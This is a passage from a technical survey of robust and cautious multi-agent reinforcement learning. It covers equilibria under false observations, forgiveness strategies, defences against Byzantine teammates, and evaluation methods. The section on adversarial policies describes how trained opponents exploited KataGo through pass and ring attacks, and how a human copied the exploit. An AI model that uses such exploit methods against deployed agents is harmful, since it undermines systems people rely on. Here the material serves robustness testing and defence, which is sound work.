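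In 2023, He and colleagues proved that an equilibrium does exist if each adversary's false observations correspond one-to-one with the true states. Han and colleagues show why this matters for a fixed adversary. If it always reports state 1 as 2, 2 as 3 and 3 as 1, each observation still identifies the true state under another name, and the problem is an ordinary Markov game. In the ring, the damaging attack is not one-to-one because it reports both state 2 and state 3 as state 1. An attacker who removes a pedestrian from a camera image also breaks the condition, because an empty road and an occupied one then produce the same image.

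The positive and negative results are compatible because they concern different errors. In an RQE, the imagined adversary changes what a player expects the others to do, but everyone still knows the state, so a program can solve each state as a separate game. When observations can be false, the states can't be solved separately, and more smoothing or risk aversion does not recover the missing information. A team that faces both unpredictable agents and false observations cannot rely on the RQE guarantees, even if its parameters meet the condition.

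### Whether players should want this equilibrium

An equilibrium that is easy to compute may not be good for the players. In the joint job with ε = 0.2, two robots without risk aversion can settle on joining 95% of the time and earn about 9.3 each. Risk aversion at τ = 5 removes this equilibrium and leaves only one, which gives each robot about 5.8.

The extreme cases of the condition raise a similar concern. As τ grows without limit, the penalty on the adversary disappears, and the player prepares for the worst whatever the other player does. As ε grows without limit, the player chooses at random. In both cases the equilibrium is easy to find because the players no longer respond to each other. The condition allows less extreme values, but it still excludes pairs of players who are both nearly rational and nearly risk-neutral.

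One reply is that people do not play Nash equilibria either. Mazumdar and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which people made mistakes and avoided risk, and in which models that included both tendencies predicted behaviour best. They checked whether the computable RQE could reproduce average human play in 13 games, 12 from Selten and Thorsten Chmura (2008) and one from Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Palfrey (2003). All were versions of matching pennies, in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. The 2003 game has the following payoffs, with the first player's listed first.

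| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 200 / 160 | 160 / 10 |
| Down | 370 / 200 | 10 / 370 |

In the Nash equilibrium, the first player chooses "up" 53% of the time and the second chooses "left" 47% of the time. The first player's two actions then have the same average payoff, about 179, but "up" yields between 160 and 200 while "down" yields either 10 or 370. A player who uses entropic risk with τ = 0.005 would value "up" at 178 and "down" at only 109. The second player also has a safe choice, "left".

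For each of the 13 games, Mazumdar and colleagues found parameters that met their condition and reproduced average human play to within 1%. This shows that the condition allows realistic behaviour. It is weaker evidence that people play an RQE, because the parameters differed from game to game and the model has four parameters to match only two numbers per game, the average chances of "up" and "left". The solver's answers also varied by about 2% between runs. A stronger test would fit the parameters on some of the games and use them to predict play in the others.

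Even a successful prediction would show only how people behave, not how they should. Zhang and Mazumdar justify using the RQE with artificial agents differently, arguing that a designer can choose how risk-averse the agents are but often cannot change the game. This argument works when one designer controls every player. If another company trained the second robot, the first designer cannot ensure that the two robots together meet the condition, or that the other robot will play its part of the equilibrium.

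## Working with partners who err, fail or are misread

An agent that treats its partner as an enemy can deprive both of the benefits of working together. Partners can fail through mistakes, breakdowns or sabotage, but a bad result is often an accident or a misunderstanding. The agent's reaction affects what the partner does next.

### One misread move

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the opponent played tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the agent's previous move. Two tit-for-tat players who see each other's moves correctly cooperate forever and average 3 per round.

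Suppose the first player once mistakes the second player's cooperation for defection. It defects in the next round, and the second player copies that defection one round later. By then the first player has seen the second cooperate again and has gone back to cooperating. From then on the two take turns defecting, each earning 5 and 0 in alternate rounds, an average of 2.5 per round. Another misreading either restores mutual cooperation or leads to mutual defection.

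Each misreading flips a move that the players would otherwise pass back and forth unchanged. After many rounds, any move is therefore as likely to be a defection as a cooperation, and because the two players misread independently, all four combinations are equally common. The average is

(3 + 0 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 2.25.

The error rate affects only how soon the players reach this average. At 1%, it takes a few hundred rounds.

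Generous tit-for-tat forgives some defections. Suppose each player cooperates after one in three of the defections it sees, and misreads a move with probability e. It answers a cooperation with a defection only if it misreads the move and does not forgive it, which has probability 2e/3. It answers a defection with a cooperation if it reads the move correctly and forgives it, or if it misreads it, for a total probability of (1 − e)/3 + e = (1 + 2e)/3. In the long run, switches in the two directions must balance, so the share of cooperative moves, x, satisfies

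x × 2e/3 = (1 − x)(1 + 2e)/3, which gives x = (1 + 2e)/(1 + 4e).

The average payoff is 3x² + 5x(1 − x) + (1 − x)².

| Misread moves | Tit-for-tat | Generous tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.25 | 2.98 |
| 5% | 2.25 | 2.91 |
| 10% | 2.25 | 2.84 |

Forgiving one defection in three is also about as generous as a player can be with these payoffs before an occasional deliberate defection becomes profitable. A partner who defects once on purpose gains 2 in that round. When it cooperates again in the next round, it meets a defection two times in three, losing 3 each time, or 2 on average. Forgiveness is a good precaution against misreading a partner, but it works poorly against a player who always defects. The generous player then earns 2/3 per round and the defector 2.33, whereas each would earn 1 without forgiveness.

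People also forgive when they know that moves can go wrong. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In the main treatments, a computer reversed each chosen move with probability 1/8, and players saw their partner's actual move but not the intended one. Each game continued to another round with probability 7/8, so games averaged eight rounds. Cooperating gave the partner between 1.5 and 4 times what it cost the player, and at the lowest ratio no equilibrium supported cooperation.

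People cooperated considerably more where cooperation could be an equilibrium, and in those games cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones. The successful strategies were lenient, meaning that players retaliated only after a second or third defection. Many were also forgiving, meaning that players tried to return to cooperation after punishing. But the players varied a great deal, and Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber concluded that they had not fully learned how others played. The errors were in carrying out moves rather than in reading them, so players knew when their own move had gone wrong and could expect retaliation.

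### Turning down a good joint job

Caution can stop cooperation from starting. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. The robots' joint job in the previous section was such a game. Suppose each player scores 4 for joint success and 0 for a failed attempt, while the safe option always gives 3, whatever the partner does.

An agent that expects its partner to join 85% of the time values joining at 0.85 × 4 = 3.4, so it should join rather than take the safe option, which is worth 3. If it allows for its estimate being 15 percentage points too high, it values joining at 0.70 × 4 = 2.8 and takes the safe option. If the estimate was right, it gives up 0.4 on average each time. The break-even point is 75%, so an allowance of less than 10 points would not have changed the decision.

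The partner loses too, and if both players reason this way, each earns 3 instead of 4. A partner who sees the agent join less than 75% of the time has good reason to stop joining, which then justifies the agent's caution. An agent that observes only its own rewards cannot discover the mistake, since the safe option yields 3 whether or not the partner would have joined.

### Learners that give up too early

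Cooperative learners can reach the same poor result without any deliberate caution. At the start of training, both agents explore, so each joins about half the time. Joining then earns 2 on average, while the safe option earns 3. Each agent learns to undervalue joining because its partner was exploring, and shifts towards the safe option, which makes joining even less rewarding for the other.

Laëtitia Matignon, Guillaume Laurent and Nadine Le Fort-Piat proposed a remedy in 2007 called hysteretic Q-learning. It uses two learning rates. If the target is higher than the stored value, the agent moves the value towards it at the usual rate α. If the target is lower, the agent uses a smaller rate β. In the stag hunt, when the partner joins with probability q, the stored value Q of joining settles where the upward and downward corrections balance:

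α q (4 − Q) = β (1 − q) Q.

With q = 0.5 and equal rates α and β, Q is 2. If β is a tenth of α, Q is about 3.6, so the agent prefers joining even though its partner joins only half the time. If the partner learns in the same way, both soon join reliably.

This optimism is harmful when failures have another cause. Suppose the task itself fails 40% of the time even when both agents join. Joining is then worth only 2.4, but the hysteretic agent values it at 3.75, so it keeps joining and gets 0.6 less per attempt than the safe option would give.

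Lenient learning, which Liviu Panait, Keith Sullivan and Sean Luke introduced in 2006, reduces the optimism over time. Early in training, the agent ignores many of the low rewards that follow an action, assuming that its partner has not yet learned its part. Later it counts more of them. In a simple version, the agent tries an action several times and learns only from the best result. With three tries and a partner who joins half the time, the average best result is 4 × (1 − 0.5³) = 3.5, enough to make joining attractive. With the unreliable job, the same rule gives 3.7 at first, but once the agent counts every result, the value falls to 2.4 and the agent returns to the safe option. The designer has to choose how quickly leniency fades, because if it fades before the partner has learned to join, the agents give up on joining, as ordinary learners do.

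These rules do the opposite of the cautious target in Q(κ), which gives extra weight to the worst action. Optimism is appropriate when failures will disappear as the partner learns, and pessimism when faults will continue after training.

### Caution that makes agents do more

Caution can also improve cooperation. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, studied teams in which all agents share a reward but each is penalized for its own effort. An agent may learn to free-ride, leaving the work to its training partner. It then does badly with a new partner that also free-rides.

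The remedy uses the risk-averse equilibrium (RQE) of the previous section, in which each player prepares for an imagined adversary that distorts the others' strategies but incurs a penalty for doing so. The worst thing a partner can do to a free-rider is stop working, so a risk-averse agent has a reason to do some of the work itself.

In one of the paper's examples, two agents each receive 1 if at least one of them does a job, and an agent that does it loses 0.4. With smoothing of 0.2 and no risk aversion, the game has three equilibria. In one, each agent does the job 56% of the time. In the other two, a "worker" does it 88% of the time and a free-rider 20%. As risk aversion (τ) increases, the unequal equilibria move closer to the equal one and merge with it at a τ of about 0.8. At τ = 2, each agent does the job 65% of the time.

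| Pair | Average payoff per agent |
|---|---|
| Worker and free-rider trained together | 0.69 |
| Two workers from different pairs | 0.63 |
| Two free-riders from different pairs | 0.27 |
| Two risk-averse agents (τ = 2) | 0.62 |

The worker and the free-rider do best together, because they rarely do the job twice. If a designer instead combines agents from different pairs at random, those trained without risk aversion average 0.57, while the risk-averse ones still average 0.62. In this game, risk aversion improves the score with an unfamiliar partner, although it lowers the score with a familiar one.

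In another example, caution helps even with a familiar partner. Two robots push an object, and their forces should add up to 6. Each robot's loss is half the square of the shortfall plus half the square of its own force, ignoring a constant added by the randomness in their actions. Without risk aversion, each pushes with a force of 2, for a loss of 4, because neither considers how its effort benefits the other. The best equal force would be 2.4, for a loss of 3.6. Risk aversion makes each robot push harder in case its partner pushes less, so a moderate amount moves both towards 2.4. Too much moves them past 2.4 towards 3, where the loss is 4.5.

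Qu and colleagues prove that in games of this type the shared reward rises with risk aversion, as long as the equilibrium exists. For two-player games with finitely many actions, they also prove that the players' costs of effort differ by at most δ in every equilibrium if τ exceeds C/δ², where C depends on the game and the smoothing.

The second theorem guarantees equal effort but not high effort. The stag hunt meets the theorem's conditions if both players receive a shared reward of 7 when both join and 3 otherwise, and joining subtracts 3 from a player's own payoff. As τ grows, the players approach the strategy with the best worst case, which here is the safe option, so neither free-rides but they never hunt the stag.

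The games differ in how a partner's failure changes the value of the agent's own work. The failure makes that work more valuable if one agent can do the job alone, but useless if the job needs both. Caution therefore leads the agent to do more in the first case and withdraw in the second. Before training, a designer can often tell which case applies by asking whether the agent could finish the task alone. Many real tasks contain both kinds of work, and for those only testing can show which effect is stronger.

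### Tests with unfamiliar partners

To train agents in larger tasks, Qu and colleagues developed SRPO (strategically risk-averse policy optimisation), which adds the imagined adversary to PPO. Each agent practises with this adversary in its partner's place. The penalty for deviating from the partner's policy keeps the adversary close to that policy as it changes during training, so the agent prepares for a somewhat worse version of its partner rather than a fully hostile one.

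In the baseline, independent PPO, each agent learns from its own experience with its partner. Both methods had the same number of interactions with the environment. After training, agents from separate runs played together without further learning, a test called cross-play.

In a small kitchen game, two agents on a 5×5 grid carried onions to a pot. They shared 1 point for picking up an onion and 10 for delivering it, while each lost 0.2 points per move and 2 per collision. In all 30 training runs, the ordinary method produced a pair in which one agent avoided moving and left the work to the other. With τ = 10, both SRPO agents worked, and they scored higher both with their training partners and with strangers. The free-riding remained at small values of τ and disappeared above a threshold. One agent can cook alone in this game, so caution should help here.

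In a game of tag like the one in the previous section, SRPO pairs of chasers scored slightly lower than ordinary pairs in their training conditions, but higher with unfamiliar partners and against a new runner. In Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and exchange hints, SRPO agents' scores also fell less when they changed partners. Earlier work had found that more random exploration during training was enough to improve cross-play in Hanabi, but this did not work in the kitchen or in tag.

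The last task used language models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters. Two models answered a school mathematics problem, saw each other's answers and revised their own, for three rounds in all. The table shows how often both gave the correct final answer when models of different sizes worked together.

| Model sizes (billions of parameters) | Independent PPO | SRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 60.5% | 62.2% |
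| 0.5 and 3 | 65.1% | 68.6% |
| 0.5 and 4 | 84.6% | 87.3% |
| 0.6 and 3 | 57.3% | 61.6% |
| 0.6 and 4 | 71.1% | 84.8% |
| 3 and 4 | 70.9% | 73.2% |

When the partner was a small model without this training, SRPO raised the trained model's own accuracy by 1.6 to 8.4 percentage points. The models' accuracy before the debate was about the same under both methods, so the gain seems to come from how they treat their partner's answers. Most of the differences are only two to four points, and Qu and colleagues give no margin of error. When paired with the 4-billion-parameter model, the smallest model did better than the 3-billion-parameter model did, which suggests that the score partly measures a model's willingness to adopt a better answer.

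The results support SRPO as an improvement on independent PPO, which is not specifically designed to prepare agents for unfamiliar partners. The experiments did not compare SRPO with the most common alternative, training against a varied population of partners, or test it with human partners.

### Keeping a belief about a suspect partner

Neither forgiveness nor a fair share of effort will make a faulty or hostile teammate cooperate. Computer scientists call such an agent Byzantine, after a puzzle about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them may be traitors. A Byzantine agent can do anything while appearing to work normally. In the takeover of one of two controllers, discussed earlier, either agent could be the victim, but only temporarily. Here the same agents stay compromised, and the others do not know which ones.

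One response is to keep a belief about who is compromised and update it as in a POMDP. Suppose a sound partner fails to join 5% of the time and a compromised one 50%, and the agent starts with a 1% suspicion that its partner is compromised. Each failure multiplies the odds by 10, so the suspicion rises to 9% after one failure and 50% after two. With the payoffs of the stag hunt, joining is worth more than the safe option as long as the suspicion is below 44%. The agent therefore keeps joining after one failure but stops after two. If it then sees the partner join once, the suspicion falls to 35% and it joins again.

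The calculation gives the agent a reason to forgive a partner's errors and a point at which to stop. In 2023, Simin Li, Jun Guo and colleagues built the idea into a training method that uses a prior belief about which agents are compromised. But the belief is reliable only if the assumed failure rates are accurate. A saboteur that knows those rates can also behave well until the stakes are high. Twenty good moves in a row would lower the agent's estimate of the chance that its partner is compromised from 50% to less than 0.001%.

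### Checking what teammates report

Agents that learn together often exchange messages, and a compromised message can mislead all of them. Lee and Panagou (2026), in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, consider a network of agents that all observe the same states and actions but have private costs, and that must find the policy with the lowest average cost. Each agent updates its Q-values using its own cost, as in ordinary Q-learning, and also moves them towards its neighbours' values, so that all the agents approach the Q-values for the average cost.

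Earlier defences discarded the most extreme values an agent received. But honest agents have different costs, so an extreme value may be true. If three honest agents report 1, 2 and 9, their average is 4, but discarding the extremes leaves 2. Such methods can generally guarantee only that the agents end up near the right values.

In Lee and Panagou's method, agents check where a value came from instead of whether it looks plausible. Each agent sends its value to its neighbours, who pass it on to theirs. If an attacker can corrupt at most F links in each round of messages, an agent uses a value only when at least 3F + 1 of the copies it receives agree (four copies if F is 1). In the first round, the attacker can mislead the agents at both ends of each corrupted link, or up to 2F agents. In the second, it can corrupt up to F more copies on their way to any one agent. At most 3F copies can therefore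 be false, so a value with 3F + 1 matching copies must be genuine.

The agents' values then converge to exactly what they would have learned without an attack. The network must have enough overlapping connections, a condition a computer can check efficiently, unlike those many earlier methods required. The agents also have to communicate more. An agent with 20 neighbours may have to pass on 20 values to each of them, 400 in all, at every step. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026) extends the approach from tables to policies and value estimates with adjustable parameters. Its convergence proof covers value estimates that are weighted sums of features.

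Both results assume that every agent is honest and only the links are compromised. If an agent lies about its own value, every copy contains the same false value. Lee and Panagou accept this limit because earlier work showed that finding the exact optimum is generally impossible when the agents themselves may be Byzantine.

### Saboteurs who never need to lie

Checking messages also doesn't protect against harmful actions. In Sun and Wang (2026), *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, a central planner chooses an action for every agent, but an unknown, fixed group of agents may take different actions instead. The planner knows its plan and sees the rewards and resulting states, but not which actions the agents carried out. It tries to find the plan that gives the best result under the worst sabotage this group could commit.

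If the saboteurs see the honest agents' choices before they act, the problem is a robust MDP with a rectangular set of models, and a deterministic plan is good enough. Otherwise, the planner may need to randomise. Suppose a team of two agents, one of them compromised, earns 1 when both choose the same door. A saboteur who sees the honest agent's choice always picks the other door, so the team earns nothing. If the saboteur has to choose without seeing it, the honest agent can toss a coin and the team averages 0.5.

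The planner may be unable to learn how vulnerable it is. Suppose an honest agent can carry a load along the left or the right corridor, and a compromised teammate could block one of them but has not yet done so. Every trip succeeds, so the planner's observations are the same whichever corridor is vulnerable. Any method of choosing between the corridors will therefore use the vulnerable one on at least half the trips, on average, in at least one of the two cases. Sun and Wang use a pair of cases like this to prove that no algorithm can guarantee security from such observations alone.

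They separate the planner's total shortfall in security into two parts. One is how far its actual results fell below the best guaranteed result, which the planner can reduce by learning. The other, the response gap, is how much worse the sabotage could have been. Their algorithm keeps the first part below an amount that grows as

H²S√(AK),

apart from logarithmic factors, for K episodes of H steps with S states and A joint actions. It never tries to identify the saboteurs. If they always do their worst, the response gap is zero and the planner learns a secure plan. A restrained saboteur is therefore harder to prepare for than one that attacks at full strength from the beginning.

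The guarantee is far from practical use. With ten states, ten steps and four joint actions, it takes about 84 billion episodes before the bound, including its constants, is tighter than the obvious limit on what the team can lose. The algorithm also relies on a planning step for which Sun and Wang give no efficient method.

### What ordinary tuning can do

In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested how much such failures harm teams trained by standard methods. They ran 82,620 experiments on 18 simulated tasks in which agents controlled robot hands, groups of drones, traffic or power grid voltage. They trained teams with MADDPG, MAPPO and a related algorithm, HAPPO, changing one training setting at a time, which gave 34 versions, each with five random seeds.

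Each team faced 13 kinds of disturbance. Six affected observations and six affected actions, with random, short-sighted or learned attacks on either one agent or all of them. The thirteenth changed features of the environment, such as mass or speed. Robustness was the team's return while the disturbance continued. Resilience was its return afterwards, starting from the state the disturbance left it in. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, generous tit-for-tat is resilient in this sense because it resumes cooperation after a misreading, while tit-for-tat keeps retaliating.

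A team that copes with harder surroundings can still recover badly from a disturbance. In one drone task, the policy handled more and larger obstacles but did badly when the drones started close to their goal after a disturbance. The policy had been learned on approaches from farther away, so one drone accelerated too hard and overshot.

The teams that cooperated best were usually also the most robust and resilient under mild disturbances, but this relationship weakened as disturbances became more severe. Protection against one kind of disturbance did not imply protection against another. A team that coped with faulty actions could still fail when its observations were wrong, and a team that coped with small errors in every agent could fail when a single agent went badly wrong. MADDPG did better when actions were disturbed, while the other two algorithms did better when observations were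 disturbed.

In half of the 18 tasks, changing a single training setting mattered more than changing the algorithm. When Li and colleagues chose the best settings for each task, the averages improved considerably. They then used the same settings to train teams with ERNIE, a method for making teams robust.

| Average improvement over default settings | Cooperation | Robustness | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
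| Standard algorithms | 52.6% | 34.8% | 60.3% |
| ERNIE | 89.4% | 65.8% | 83.0% |

Each row compares a tuned method with the same method at its default settings. The table shows that comparing an ordinary team with a robust one can be misleading if only one has been tuned, but it does not show that a well-tuned ordinary team beats a robust one. Li and colleagues also chose the settings by the same measures they report, so tuning will probably help a team less when it meets a disturbance its designers did not test.

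One of the most reliable changes was to save the version of the team with the best combined score for cooperation, robustness and resilience, instead of the last version. This raised robustness by 13.6% and the other two measures by less than 3%. Another reliable change was to let the network that estimates values learn faster than the one that chooses actions. Neither change needs an adversary in training, whereas SRPO and ERNIE change what the agents train against. Choosing the best version still requires tests with disturbances.

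Other advice depended on the task. Using one network for all agents usually made teams worse, but it helped in traffic control, where the agents have similar jobs. Li and colleagues also recommend switching to the Leaky ReLU activation function and turning off generalised advantage estimation, a common method of smoothing estimates of how good an action was. Each change helped on its own, but both had negative weights when the researchers analysed combinations of settings. Turning off the smoothing also cut a simulated running robot's score from 19,273 to 6,629.

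## Testing a cautious agent and setting its level of caution

A cautious agent can do badly by being too careless or too careful, and its average return does not show which. A thorough test first measures the agent's return without any disturbance. It then tests the agent against opponents trained to beat it, under disturbances beyond the range used in training, and with opponents and partners it has not encountered before. Every result should include the mean, the spread, and the worst cases.

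### Return without disturbance

The undisturbed return shows whether the agent can do its task and how much return it gives up for protection. Without it, a robustness score can be meaningless, because an agent that ignores its sensors earns the same return however false its observations are.

*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) tested agents on landing a spacecraft and driving on a highway. The agents used DQN, PPO or SAC (soft actor-critic, another common learning algorithm). Gradient attacks changed each observation by up to 0.05, and the paper tested a range of defences designed to clean up observations before the agent received them. Each score below is the agent's return, averaged over several attack sizes, divided by its return with neither attack nor defence, so 1 means no loss.

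| Agent and attack | No defence | Averaging the last three observations | Clipping outliers | Replacing suspicious observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lander, DQN, one-step attack | 0.79 | 0.81 | −0.45 | −2.02 |
| Lander, SAC, ten-step attack | 0.59 | 0.75 | −0.85 | −0.63 |
| Highway, SAC, ten-step attack | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Highway, PPO, ten-step attack | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

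In the first three rows, clipping outliers and replacing suspicious observations did far more damage than the attacks. Averaging helped the landers but almost halved the return of the SAC agent on the highway, although the paper's abstract calls averaging's performance consistently strong. The attack alone had no measurable effect on that agent, so the defence caused almost all of the loss.

The PPO agent on the highway scored 1.00 with every combination of attack and defence. Either perfect robustness or a policy that always takes the same action could produce this result. A tester can check for the second by comparing the agent with the best policy that ignores its observations, like the Freeway player that always moves forward. On the lander task, the PPO agent scored above 1 under most attacks. Mohan and colleagues explain that it had learned the task badly and that small random changes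 sometimes improved its play.

The attacks also used only the agent's network and ignored the defence. An attacker who knew that the agent averaged its last three observations could plan for that, so the scores for the defended agents may be too high.

### An opponent trained to beat one agent

An agent can do well against every opponent its designer has thought of and still have a weakness that a new opponent can learn to exploit. In 2020, Adam Gleave and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated robots. They froze one robot's policy and trained an opponent against it. The opponent could only move around in the same world, not alter the robot's sensors or motors, so the robot's observations were accurate but unlike those it had seen in training. Researchers call such an opponent an adversarial policy.

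Those robots were not especially skilled, so stronger agents might not have such weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and they capture each other's stones by enclosing them. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, and in an idealised form, such self-play converges to a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit.

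The adversary started with a random network and learned by playing against frozen copies of KataGo. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This required being able to run the network on any position, but not access to its weights. An untrained adversary would lose every game against the final version of KataGo, so training began with early versions and moved to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

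The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without look-ahead, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. It claimed one corner of the board and left a few stones scattered in KataGo's much larger area. KataGo passed, as players do when they consider the game finished, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. Under the scoring rules in use, KataGo got no points for territory that still contained enemy stones, so it lost.

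Wang and colleagues then changed KataGo so that it could not pass until passing was harmless. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version. But when they repeated the training, the new adversary exploited a different weakness. It led KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring and then captured the whole group. For most of each game KataGo lost, its network estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, and it often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

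| KataGo's defence | Positions KataGo examined per move | Result for the ring attack |
|---|---|---|
| Passing rule | None | Won 100% of 1,048 games |
| Passing rule | 4,096 | Won 95.7% of 1,052 games |
| None | 1 million | Won 82% of 50 games |
| None | 10 million | Won 72% of 50 games |
| Training on ring positions | 32 | Won none of 50 games |
| Training on ring positions, adversary retrained | 4,096 | Won 47% of 400 games |
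| Training on ring positions, adversary retrained | 100,000 | Won 17.5% of 40 games |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching more positions helped, but KataGo still lost most of its games at 10 million positions per move, a search that takes more than an hour on good home hardware.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the old adversary no longer won against the improved program in the 50-game test. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, using about half as much computation as before, it started winning again with a slightly different version of the attack. Testing against only the old adversary would have missed this remaining weakness. Each win now took more computation, so they think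 that much more training of this kind for KataGo might make beating it take too much computation to be practical.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested three defences, including one that replaced KataGo's type of neural network with another. One defended program withstood the original ring attack, but an adversary retrained with only 8% of the computation spent on the defence beat the program with a slight variant. The paper argues that Go should be an easy case for robustness, because the programs play far better than people and the game is adversarial. Its goal is a program that makes no mistakes a person could easily correct and that no adversary trained with little computation can reliably beat.

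The adversaries beat KataGo, which beats strong players, but they were so bad at Go that amateurs could beat them. A high rating or a long record of wins therefore doesn't show that an agent is robust. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before.

A tester should train an adversary against the finished agent, including all its defences, and repeat this after every change. In Wang and colleagues' tests, an adversary that beat one version of KataGo did not always beat earlier or later ones. The tester should also report how much computation the adversary used, since a failed attack shows only that this amount was not enough. A successful attack gives a minimum for the agent's exploitability. A program can calculate exploitability exactly for a small poker game, but not for Go.

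### Disturbances beyond the trained range

An agent may learn to handle the disturbances it trains with and fail just outside their range. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 robust methods with 6 ordinary ones under 220 disturbances, most of them changes to the physics of a simulated task. One robust method, domain randomisation, draws new physical properties for each training episode. For walking robots, it varied gravity, body shape and motor strength by up to 10% during training, while the tests changed them by up to 40%.

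The robust methods led by 10.3 points under the mildest disturbances and by 5.1 under the strongest, on a scale where 0 is roughly a random policy and 100 is an expert or similar reference. Both groups' scores fell as the disturbances grew. Part of the lead came from the learning algorithms that the robust methods build on, so the next table compares methods with their own base algorithms where the library had a suitable match. Online methods learn by acting, while offline methods learn from a fixed set of recordings.

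| Type of robust method | Gain over its base algorithm | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Online, trains in disturbed environments | 6.6 | 3.8 to 9.6 |
| Online, changes how the agent learns | 5.5 | 2.8 to 8.3 |
| Offline, changes how the agent learns | 3.8 | 0.8 to 6.4 |
| Offline, trains on generated futures | 2.5 | −0.3 to 4.9 |
| Offline, alters or adds to the recordings | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.1 |

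Each row is based on only one to three methods. The online methods kept a clear advantage, but the ATLA methods in the second row trained for about 5 million steps, compared with 2 million for ordinary PPO. Some of the gain may come from this extra training. Chen and colleagues kept the difference because the original ATLA experiments had it too.

The averages over the 220 disturbances leave out the undisturbed condition, so they do not directly show how much robustness lowers performance on the normal task. The lead was largest under the mildest disturbances, which suggests that the robust methods as a group lost little there. Individual methods can still lose a lot. The smoothness penalty, for example, halved the undisturbed score on HalfCheetah in the 2021 ATLA experiments.

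A method's intended purpose was a poor predictor of which disturbances it protected against. A version of ATLA that trains against false observations did best among the online methods both when observations were wrong and when actions were wrong. Domain randomisation, designed for changes in physics, also did best with delays. A tester should therefore try every kind of disturbance the agent may meet, not only the kind its training was meant to cover.

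Tests should also combine disturbances. When Chen and colleagues combined changes in physics with delays and noise, the strongest online and offline methods both fell below half their undisturbed scores on both tasks tested. On the hopping robot, delays alone cut the score by about two-thirds, because a robot that has to balance falls over if it acts late.

The size of a disturbance does not predict its effect. Chen and colleagues tested a model that controls a two-armed robot from camera images. Blurring changed the images by only 13% but reduced performance to a third of normal, while brightening changed them about seven times as much and had almost no effect.

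### Unfamiliar opponents and partners

For teams, the cross-play test from the previous section reveals habits that work only with familiar partners and shows whether caution has made the agent withdraw from joint work.

Testing an adversary against agents it did not train on shows whether a weakness belongs to one agent or is more general. Wang and colleagues' adversary had trained only against KataGo, yet it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. People adapted the attack much better than the adversary did. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games, then beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90% of games without a computer's help. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used the attack against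 several more programs. Keeping a program's network secret therefore gives limited protection if an attacker can practise on a similar one.

### Spread and worst cases

An average can hide the failures that caution is supposed to prevent. On the cliff grid, if something pushes the agent down on 0.2% of its moves along the edge, it falls on about one trip in 50. Its median return is −13 and its average about −15, but a trip with a fall returns about −120. A test of 20 trips would include no falls two times out of three. Even after 100 trips without a fall, the true rate could be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence.

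Averaging over attack sizes creates the same problem. RoAd-RL's score is the area under a curve of return against attack size. An agent that kept its full return up to an attack size of 0.025, and whose return then fell steadily to zero at 0.05, would still score 0.75. The software can also calculate CVaR and the worst percentiles, which would make such a failure easier to see.

Testers should also measure harm separately from success. Chen and colleagues had a robot arm open a drawer while keeping the strain on its joints within a limit. They compared domain randomisation with SPiDR, a method designed to be robust and safe. Each method completed the task in 99.6% of episodes, but SPiDR stayed within the limit in 84% of episodes and domain randomisation in none.

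### Choosing the level of caution

The level of caution should depend on how often things go wrong, which a designer can sometimes estimate from records. On the cliff grid, the edge is the best route only if pushes occur on fewer than about 0.2% of moves. If the agent has made 300 exposed moves without a push, the simplest estimate of the push rate is zero, but a rate of 1% would produce such a run 5% of the time. An agent that plans for 1% as the upper limit avoids the edge. After 1,500 moves without a push, the limit falls to 0.2%, so the agent becomes less cautious as evidence accumulates.

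The designer can compare a sensor's readings with those of a more accurate instrument and base the perturbation set on the errors. Records of an opponent's past behavior are much less useful, because the opponent may be waiting for a better moment to attack.

Without good records, the designer can train agents at several levels of caution and plot each one's undisturbed return against its return under attack. Doing this on the cliff grid might produce these three routes. The last column assumes that the agent is pushed on 1% of its moves above the cliff and climbs back to its row after each push.

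| Route | Return without pushes | Average return with pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Along the edge | −13 | −24.3 |
| One row higher | −15 | −15.3 |
| Top row | −17 | −17.2 |

The top row is worse than the row below it in both columns, so the designer can rule it out at this push rate. It would be the best route only if pushes occurred on more than about 4% of moves. The choice between the other two depends on how likely pushes are. The designer therefore cannot set the level of caution from the sweep alone, but can use it to rule out options that sacrifice more for less protection.

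The designer should look at the returns with and without attack, not only at their ratio. The agent in the top row keeps the largest share of its return under attack, but an agent that never moves would keep all of its return in a task with no time limit or step cost.

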